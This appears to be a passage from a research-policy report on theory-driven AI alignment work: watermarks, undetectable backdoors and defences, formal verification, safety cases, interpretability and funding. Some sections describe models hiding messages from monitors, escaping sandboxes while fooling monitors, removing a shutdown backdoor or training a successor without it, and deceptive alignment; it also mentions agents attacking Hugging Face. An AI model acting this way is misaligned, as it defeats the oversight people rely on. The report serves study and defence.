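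Their algorithm chooses the first tokens of each response with true random numbers and counts the bits of randomness used. A choice between two equally likely tokens counts as one bit, and a choice among four counts as two. Once the count is high enough, the algorithm feeds the text so far into the pseudorandom function for the tokens that follow. If the opening took 128 random bits, two responses will almost never share an opening, so the values of r will almost never repeat. If a response never reaches the required count, the algorithm leaves it unmarked.

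Soundness protects people from false accusations. Christ and colleagues cite reports of students wrongly accused of using AI because of detector results, and evidence that non-native writers of English are at greater risk. Those detectors rely on features typical of machine-written text, which a person's writing can also have, whereas a watermark detector checks for agreement with a secret key that the writer has never seen.

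The detection guarantee applies to unbroken passages, so someone who changes a word in each one can escape it. Christ and Gunn addressed this in 2024 with pseudorandom codes. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a reader can recover the message after some bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, the bits look random to everyone except the key holder, who can see the structure.

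As a simplified example, suppose the key is a list of 400 groups of three bit positions, and the code makes each group contain an even number of ones. The system uses the bits to guide its choice of tokens, and the detector later reads them back from the text. If editing has flipped 10% of the bits at random, about 76% of the groups will still be even, or 302 of the 400. In unrelated text, about 200 groups would be even, give or take 10, so the mark is easy to recognise. If editing has flipped 30% of the bits, only about 53% of the groups will be even, and the detector needs a much longer text. Real codes use larger groups and add some noise. Their security depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find such hidden patterns in noisy bits.

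Robustness has proven limits, because Christ and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable.

### SynthID and the European marking rules

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. Aaronson describes it as "extremely similar" to his own proposal. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and puts them through knock-out rounds scored using a secret key. In a live trial of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, users' ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly. This is strong evidence that a company can watermark a popular chatbot without annoying its users, but the trial did not test whether people could remove the mark.

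Checking a text for a watermark also requires a detector. Aaronson said in late 2025 that people had to apply to Google to use its detection tool and that the company had granted little access. The watermark was therefore of limited use to the many colleagues who had asked him how to tell whether their students were cheating. But if anyone could use the detector, a student could keep rewording an essay until the detector no longer recognised it.

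Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. It does not require a particular technique, so a provider may use something other than a watermark.

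### Provenance and hidden messages

A watermark helps establish where a text came from more than whether the model is aligned. Harmful advice from a watermarked model carries the same mark as good advice. Aaronson argues that most of the misuses he could think of, such as mass propaganda or impersonation, depend on concealing that an AI system wrote the text. Watermarks are therefore useful against people who misuse a model, but not against a model with the wrong goal.

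The mathematics of watermarks bears more directly on alignment when the model itself hides messages in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. Christ and colleagues note that the usual definition of secure steganography, applied to a language model, amounts to undetectability. Two copies of a model that shared a key could therefore, in principle, exchange messages that no efficient monitor would detect.

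UK AISI doubts that current models could easily do this. Cryptographically strong steganography usually needs a longer chain of computation than a language model performs internally, and it is unclear whether training would reward a model for learning it. Weaker codes are a more immediate concern. UK AISI cites experiments in which models developed ciphers without being told to. Paraphrasing easily removes watermarks, and it could remove hidden messages too. A developer could have a second model reword a message before passing it on, though the message may lose useful detail.

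### Backdoors, filters and a hidden off switch

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, also under standard assumptions, that there are computational barriers to blocking harmful content with external filters on a model's prompts and answers.

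Aaronson has suggested that developers could use an undetectable backdoor as an off switch. The switch would respond to a secret phrase, and the model could not find it by examining its own weights. This might help with a model that has a reason to disable an ordinary switch. But Aaronson points out that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. The model could surround itself with code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the switch. He considers it an open problem to define a backdoor that a model could remove only by giving up abilities it has reason to keep.

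### The defendability game

A defender who cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor may still be able to tell when an input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest model from an agreed class and a distribution of inputs.
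2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but may differ from the honest model on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender sees either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. She has full access to the model's code.

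The trigger has to be drawn at random, after the honest model is chosen. If the attacker could choose the trigger, nothing would distinguish the altered model from the honest one, since each would disagree with the other on one input. If the draw came first, the attacker could start with a model that already had a backdoor and remove it, which would reverse the roles of the two models.

The defender can win by collecting examples of the model's behavior, training a replacement on them, and comparing the two on the suspicious input. Suppose the attacker altered the answers to at most one input in a million. If the defender collects about 200,000 random examples, the chance that they include any altered answer is below 20%. If they include none, the replacement will probably give the unaltered answer to the trigger. She repeats this with fresh examples and rejects the input if most of the replacements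 disagree with the model.

How well this works depends on how flexible the class of models is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "sound the alarm above t degrees" have a VC dimension of 1. For a single temperature, t can be set so that the alarm sounds or so that it doesn't, but no choice of t makes the alarm sound at the colder of two temperatures and not at the warmer.

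Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computation can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If ε is one in a million, their method loses at most about 0.015% of the time when the VC dimension is 10, but the defender may do no better than chance when it is a billion. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so without limits on computation, defending and learning are about equally hard.

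#### Defenders with limited computation

In practice, the defender also has to finish in a reasonable time. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can use examples to find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a function that is nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, by the method above. But the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled in the way most cryptographers believe possible.

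Defence can also be easier than learning. The most natural example is a decision tree, which checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches an answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the checks made for the suspicious input and reject it if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 end points and the backdoor changes the answer to at most one input in 2^60. Only one input in 2^30 follows any given path of 30 questions, so a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of following a path that long. The trigger follows one path in the honest tree and another, with the opposite answer, in the altered tree. If both paths had at most 29 questions, at least one input in 2^58 would follow both and get different answers from the two trees, which is more than the assumed limit of one in 2^60. So at least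 one of the paths has 30 or more questions. It is almost certainly the path in the altered tree, because the trigger was a random input to the honest tree.

This defence looks at how the model reaches its answer, without running the model on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and the Alignment Research Center, where they did the work, hopes to find others. A simple extension to logical formulas fails. It would flag an input that gives some part of the formula an unusual combination of values, but a colleague found a formula whose rare trigger produces only common combinations. The main open problem, which UK AISI's agenda also lists, is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

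### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose removing backdoors from a model without trying to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

In one example, a tax authority buys a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its developer has built it so that a tiny change in how a taxpayer writes the address makes any return pass as honest. The developer can then sell the trick to tax evaders. Testing the model on ordinary returns would not reveal the problem, because ordinary taxpayers do not know which change to make.

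The defence builds on self-correction, an idea from the 1980s for getting reliable answers out of a faulty program. It works when the right answers follow a known pattern. If f is linear with no constant term, then for any r

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a model should return 7 times its input x, with all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 101 is kept. An attacker supplies a model that is correct except at x = 20, where it returns 0 instead of 39. A user who needs the answer for 20 picks a random r, say 50. She asks the model about 20 + 50 = 70 and gets 86, then asks about 50 and gets 47. Subtracting 47 from 86 gives her the correct answer, 39, without asking the model about 20.

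Each of her two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the attacker cannot steer her towards the one the model gets wrong. She gets a wrong result only if r is 0 or 20, which happens about 2% of the time. If she repeats the procedure 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is less than one in 30 million. She does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor or look at its code.

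The trick fails for ordinary measurements, such as height or income, which lie within a limited range. Adding r may take the input outside that range, where the model's outputs are meaningless. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x, and extend the line through the model's outputs at those points to estimate the output at x. Small errors at the two points grow in proportion to the number of input variables, because the points tend to be far from x. They repeat the procedure and take the median, so that a few badly wrong outputs don't spoil the estimate. The number of queries does not depend on the number of variables, whereas learning the function from scratch would take more examples as the number of variables grew.

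The paper also gives a version for polynomials, and one that produces a complete clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In each case, the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest number of examples. The right answers must also come close to following the assumed pattern, which she generally has to take on trust. This second condition doesn't depend on the model, so an attacker who controls only the model cannot break it.

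### Do the results apply to trained language models?

Self-correction has no obvious counterpart for most chatbot requests. Nobody knows how to turn a request for legal advice, for example, into two random requests whose answers combine into the right one. Rewording the request is a weaker substitute, because all the versions stay close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a similar defence, which averages a model's answers over nearby inputs, fails against backdoors because the attacker can corrupt all the inputs near the chosen one while barely reducing the model's average accuracy. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that self-correction techniques could one day protect real systems.

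The negative results do not transfer directly to language models either. UK AISI notes that one of the main undetectable backdoors from 2022 needs a network with a special algebraic structure, and asks for a method that needs less structure. Aaronson reports that other researchers have found technical issues in the 2022 paper, and he thinks more work is needed to clarify the situation. The theorem therefore does not prove that inspecting a language model is hopeless, though language models may still be vulnerable to such backdoors.

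*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on language models. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which specify how the model should respond to each input. A model that acquires a backdoor this way has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

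Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the original model to recognise those triggers. Accuracy measures how well each side told new triggers from harmless inputs, and guessing would score 50%. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the last gives the range across three attacks, each averaged over the models.

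| Secret rule for triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three attacks from earlier research | 79–90% | 80–88% |

In the second row, the attacker's models fitted most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. In every setting, either the attacker's backdoor did not work or the defender could reconstruct it.

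This is encouraging for a developer who worries about contaminated training data, but the result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part to get. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely trigger phrases. The tool provided good enough examples when the trigger required up to eight phrases together, but when the trigger required ten, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training, which are the methods behind the known cryptographic backdoors.

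Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which a system cooperates only while it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The situations in which a deceptive system misbehaves depend on its design and training rather than on a random draw. A defence that trains a replacement model is also less reassuring against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process produced the deception and might produce it again.

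They think mechanistic defences may do better, because the part of a model that detects whether the model is still in training might behave differently on a trigger than on most other inputs. They also call for versions of the game that give the defender information about the model's training, which might reveal a trigger that is hidden in the finished weights.

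## Formal verification, safety engineering, neuroscience and singular learning theory

If a model's weights can contain behaviour that no inspector can find, a developer may do better to check the model's outputs. Formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification, is one way to do this. Alignment researchers have also borrowed from safety engineering, neuroscience and a branch of mathematical statistics.

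### Formal verification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

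Suppose an AI system writes a rule for the pump on a 100-litre tank that must never overflow. In the world model, at most 5 litres flow into the tank each minute, and the pump removes 8 litres a minute when it is on. The rule runs the pump for the next minute whenever the level is above 90 litres. If the level is 90 litres or less, it can rise to at most 95 in the next minute, and if it is above 90, it falls by at least 3. A tank that starts below 90 litres therefore never holds more than 95.

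The proof covers every possible pattern of inflow, including those that nobody tested. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proof also means that, as with self-proving models, nobody has to trust the system that produced the answer.

Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting anything. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

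#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that the physical world is too complex to model accurately. If a storm brought 12 litres a minute, the tank would overflow even with the pump on, although the proof would still be valid. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

They point out that a world model can allow for its own errors. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 per step gives a guarantee of only about 37%, while one in a million gives 99.9%. A model can also give a range of possibilities instead of a single prediction, as the tank model does for inflow, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way. But a wide range can make a proof impossible. If the inflow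 could be 12 litres a minute indefinitely, no rule for this pump would be safe.

Their second reply is that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complex plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing because the system might hold its knowledge in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. A safety guarantee also has to cover every way of causing harm, while an attacker needs only one plan to work.

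They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because an engineer who sees the 5-litre limit written down may think to ask about storms. But an explicit assumption can still be false. Anthropic considers it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically.

#### The Safeguarded AI programme

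The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because he expected rapidly improving general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026, his successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had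 become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

An American military research programme called HACMS set a good precedent for this. It put formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing such proofs by hand takes more work as systems grow, and Ammann hopes AI agents can do most of it. People would still have to check the specifications and assumptions. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a cybersecurity product. AI will verify the product, and another team will attack it using AI tools.

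This work could protect power grids and water systems from attacks by AI systems, but it does not make them aligned. It might still improve training indirectly, since Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the tools to train models that write code with proofs attached. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of test cases, because the proof has to cover every case. However, the training would reward the intended behaviour only if the specification captured it.

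### Safety engineering

Safety cases, structured arguments like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate, come from hazardous industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and aviation. Britain extended them to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators must show how they will control the main hazards, rather than only follow a list of rules.

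The argument in a safety case links a claim, such as "this training run will not damage outside computers", to the evidence for it. Suppose tests suggest that a model escapes its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, in one run out of 1,000, and that a monitor misses one escape in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in a million runs. But a model able to escape may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of actual escapes, one goes unnoticed every 2,000 runs. The test results could be the same in both situations, so the safety case depends on the argument connecting those results to the claim.

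*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Developers can no longer make the first argument once models become capable enough. Buhl and colleagues attempted the third, trustworthiness, in their debate-based sketch.

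#### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

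The proposal followed several security incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its guidelines cover the following, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- Alignment: developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested.
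- Containment: they should have models from the training run attack the sandbox to find its weaknesses.
- Monitoring: a live system should alert a member of staff and automatically pause the run before a model does harm.

The guidelines also name senior staff who must approve a run, and they ask for written dissent. They do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than existing practice, but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He objected in particular that they do not count prevented attempts at misbehaviour as incidents.

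By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. This partly answers the complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers write safety cases too late to influence the design.

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. A public review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Outside scrutiny can reduce this risk. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of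 them, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence.

Other companies have been less specific. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says only that some developers have begun exploring documentation inspired by safety cases.

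### Neuroscience and psychology

An argument that a model is trustworthy would be stronger if people could read its internal states. One of the main methods for reading them resembles a theory of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested that many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle because the brain uses a sparse code, in which only a few cells out of many are active for any one image. They had a computer learn small patterns that could be added together to rebuild patches of natural photographs, and penalised it for using many at once. The patterns it learned looked much like the edges to which the cells respond.

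Interpretability researchers face a similar problem with language models. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α × (f₁ + f₂ + ...)

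Here x is the internal state, x̂ is its reconstruction, each f is the strength of one feature and is never negative, and α sets the penalty for using features.

Suppose a state consists of the activity of two neurons, (3, 4), and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state could be 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, for a total strength of 7. It could also be 5 of the third feature alone. Both reconstructions are exact, so the penalty favours the second, which has the lower total strength. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best combination for each image, while a sparse autoencoder learns to produce one in a single step, which takes little enough computation to be practical on a large model.

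In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. This is good evidence that some features influence what a model does.

Sparse autoencoders have been less successful at practical tasks. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal states, and the team made research on them a lower priority. Other researchers found that, even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, the method produces features that look meaningful, so a feature that makes sense to a person is weak evidence about how the model works.

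A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it is less useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be better for generating hypotheses than for routine monitoring.

Alignment researchers have more recently borrowed from the psychology of consciousness. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the mind has many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a workspace they all share. People can then report that information and reason about it. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues tested language models for signatures of such a workspace. A workspace would help with oversight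 because monitors would have a small, specific place to look for whatever a model is currently using to reason. But these signatures concern how information moves through a system, so they would not establish that a model has experiences, or that everything dangerous in its processing passes through the workspace.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory concerns how a model develops its internal structure. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, so the standard statistical formulas that estimate a model's complexity by counting its weights do not apply to them.

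Watanabe's theory replaces the count with the learning coefficient, λ. Training tries to reduce the loss, the model's average error on its examples. If the lowest possible loss is 0, the volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Take a model with two weights, a and b:

| Loss | Area of settings with loss below ε | λ | Effect of making ε 100 times smaller |
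|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Proportional to ε | 1 | Area shrinks 100 times |
| a² (b has no effect) | Proportional to √ε | 1/2 | Area shrinks 10 times |

A lower λ means that more settings work nearly as well, so the solution is simpler in the sense that matters for learning. In Bayesian statistics, the cost of a solution with loss L after n examples is roughly

n × L + λ × log n

and the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 1,000 examples their costs are about 179 and 445, so the simpler solution wins. After 100,000 they are about 11,115 and 10,576, and the more accurate one wins. The theory therefore predicts that a learner can switch quite suddenly from one solution to another. Such a switch could matter for safety if the new solution behaves differently in situations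 that the training examples do not cover.

#### Measuring networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Timaeus, a research non-profit that applies the theory to alignment, uses an estimate of its value near the trained weights:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the start.
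2. Average the loss over the settings visited, and subtract the loss at the start.
3. Multiply the difference by n / log n.

If the average loss rises by 0.001 and n is one million, the estimate is about 72. Researchers at Timaeus used changes in the estimate to help divide the training of small two-layer language models into stages. The models first learned which words tend to follow others, then short phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

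Researchers have checked the estimates against known values in simplified networks with up to 100 million weights. Resolution, a new non-profit that Timaeus's leaders helped to found, says the work has practical applications at "billion-parameter scale". Its founders stand to benefit from that claim, but they also concede that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models.

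The estimates depend on the size of the steps and the strength of the pull, so comparisons between stages of one training run are more reliable than any single value. The formula also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but developers train networks with a different procedure, which may favour other solutions. λ measures complexity and does not directly measure whether behaviour is desirable. Resolution acknowledges that developers might learn from the theory when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

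### How directly each field reached practice

Safety cases have come closest to controlling how a company trains its models. OpenAI could adopt them by changing its procedures, without waiting for a theorem or a new algorithm. That also makes them easy to adopt badly, because a document can have the right structure and still rest on weak evidence.

Sparse autoencoders reached a commercial model because engineers can train them with the tools they already use. That ease of training also let researchers compare them with simpler methods and find where they did worse. Formal verification has the strongest record outside AI, but that record comes from software with precise specifications, and ARIA now applies it mainly to the systems that AI might attack. Singular learning theory already gives researchers a quantity they can measure in real networks, but to affect practice it would have to give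 developers a reason to change a training run and evidence that the change made the model safer.

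## Funding, uptake and the dispute over borrowed theory

Until 2025, alignment research attracted little money outside the AI companies. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, funded about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project and the non-profit Resolution have since brought in much larger sums, and both favour ideas from outside mainstream machine learning.

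### What the Alignment Project paid for

The fund opened on 30 July 2025. Applicants had until 10 September, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) planned to finish its first assessment a week later, according to the timetable in its *How to apply*. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

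By then, new partners had raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. These companies have an interest in what the research finds. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected and only lets the fund pay for more projects that reviewers have already vetted.

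The table shows eight of the awards. UK AISI picked LawZero, the economists and the Stanford team as examples of the fund's range. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four Canadian projects, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced its own.

| Recipients | Field | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning, with an idea from interactive proofs | A system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language |
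| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economics | Rules and incentives for controlling AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Physics | A training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Game theory | Safety guarantees for AI agents that work together |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Statistics | Whether further training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release |
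| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Statistics | Estimates of very rare failures in language models |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Physics | Simulated particle-physics data for testing theories of how models learn |
| Three research leaders at the ELLIS Institute | Machine learning | How models detect that someone is testing them |

Eight awards that were not chosen at random are too few to show how the fund divided its money between disciplines, but they show that it went beyond the four fields its backers usually mention. Jiang, for example, is working on the same problem as the Alignment Research Center, but with standard statistical tools for rare events, which she considers underused in testing language models. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether their algorithm can steer training towards a complex solution that is aligned instead of a simpler one that is not. Such steering might be needed because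 singular learning theory predicts that a learner with limited data will favour the simpler solution.

The fund announced its awards in February 2026, so few results have appeared. Two are theoretical: the preliminary paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, and the Alignment Research Center's method for networks with random weights. A third, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), is an experimental study of training a model on material about good behaviour before the final stages of training, a technique that OpenAI also investigates.

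In February UK AISI and the government said that a second funding round would open in the summer. *The Alignment Project* (UK AI Security Institute) now says that applications are closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change. The fund was meant to draw specialists into a new field, and they will need further grants to stay there. The Canadian awards last one year, with a possible second.

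### Resolution and its funder

Several people who ran the Alignment Project left UK AISI in 2026 to found Resolution with the leaders of Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving is Resolution's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The guaranteed $108 million is three times the Alignment Project's total funding, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation.

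The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans separate teams for subjects such as scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, hoping that one succeeds even if the others fail.

Academic grants are much smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin to work on AI safety and complexity theory, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds such grants. That is about 1% of Resolution's grant.

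Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and it also helped pay for the midtraining study. Resolution's founders also helped choose the Alignment Project's awards, so a few people's views about which theory is promising have shaped much of the spending. Resolution plans to give its research directors considerable autonomy, which should help, but they will all report to Irving. Resolution also concedes that it may compete with other groups for experienced researchers, who are already scarce. Its grant includes a small budget for funding work elsewhere.

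### What the companies use

Resolution's founders concede that no theory non-profit has yet changed frontier training. This fits the history of the methods described so far, but the claim is narrow, because borrowed ideas have reached commercial models when a company's own researchers took them up. Examples include the Bradley-Terry formula in RLHF, Google's SynthID watermark and Anthropic's use of sparse autoencoders, none of which required a theorem about alignment.

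Companies do not always adopt methods developed by their own researchers, either. Aaronson designed his watermark while at OpenAI, and the company never deployed it. Debate also began at OpenAI, in 2018. Eight years later, Google DeepMind published its experiment on training with debate but did not report using the method in a released model. RLHF was adopted faster. Christiano and colleagues trained agents with it in 2017, and OpenAI presented InstructGPT, which was trained with it, five years later.

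In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Irving described what he thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are relying on:

- Character training, which tries to make a model generally good. Anthropic leans towards virtue ethics, with explanations and a few fixed rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people.
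- Scalable oversight, in which models help to supervise their own training as they get stronger.
- Monitoring, both of what models do and of their internal states.

Philosophers would recognise the first of these and complexity theorists the second. But the companies have adopted the general idea of scalable oversight without the guarantees. Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified setting, that any current method would keep working for a superintelligent model.

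Irving says AI companies do hardly any theory, though they have gone from dismissing it to saying they want it. His account should be read with some caution, because he no longer works at an AI company and Resolution's case for funding depends on the companies neglecting theory. OpenAI's description of its own work is compatible with his account. OpenAI says much of its internal effort goes into methods that scale with capability, and that it learns what works by releasing stronger systems gradually and adding safeguards.

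A sound theoretical result might still go unused if it makes training too slow. Irving thinks the training methods that turn out to be safe could be 2 to 10 times slower than the alternatives. A company racing its competitors would struggle to accept that delay, though it might accept it during a temporary pause. Theorists who want their work used therefore have to worry about efficiency, or hope that governments slow the race.

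### Does good behaviour carry over to stronger models?

Much of the dispute is about whether evidence from today's models applies to much more capable ones. Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already arguing about this at OpenAI around 2018, the year they published the debate proposal together. As Irving recalls, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a sharp change once models surpass the people who supervise them, and all the data so far come from before that point.

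He gives two examples. Around 2022, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry, it would write racist poems. In Go, a program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one.

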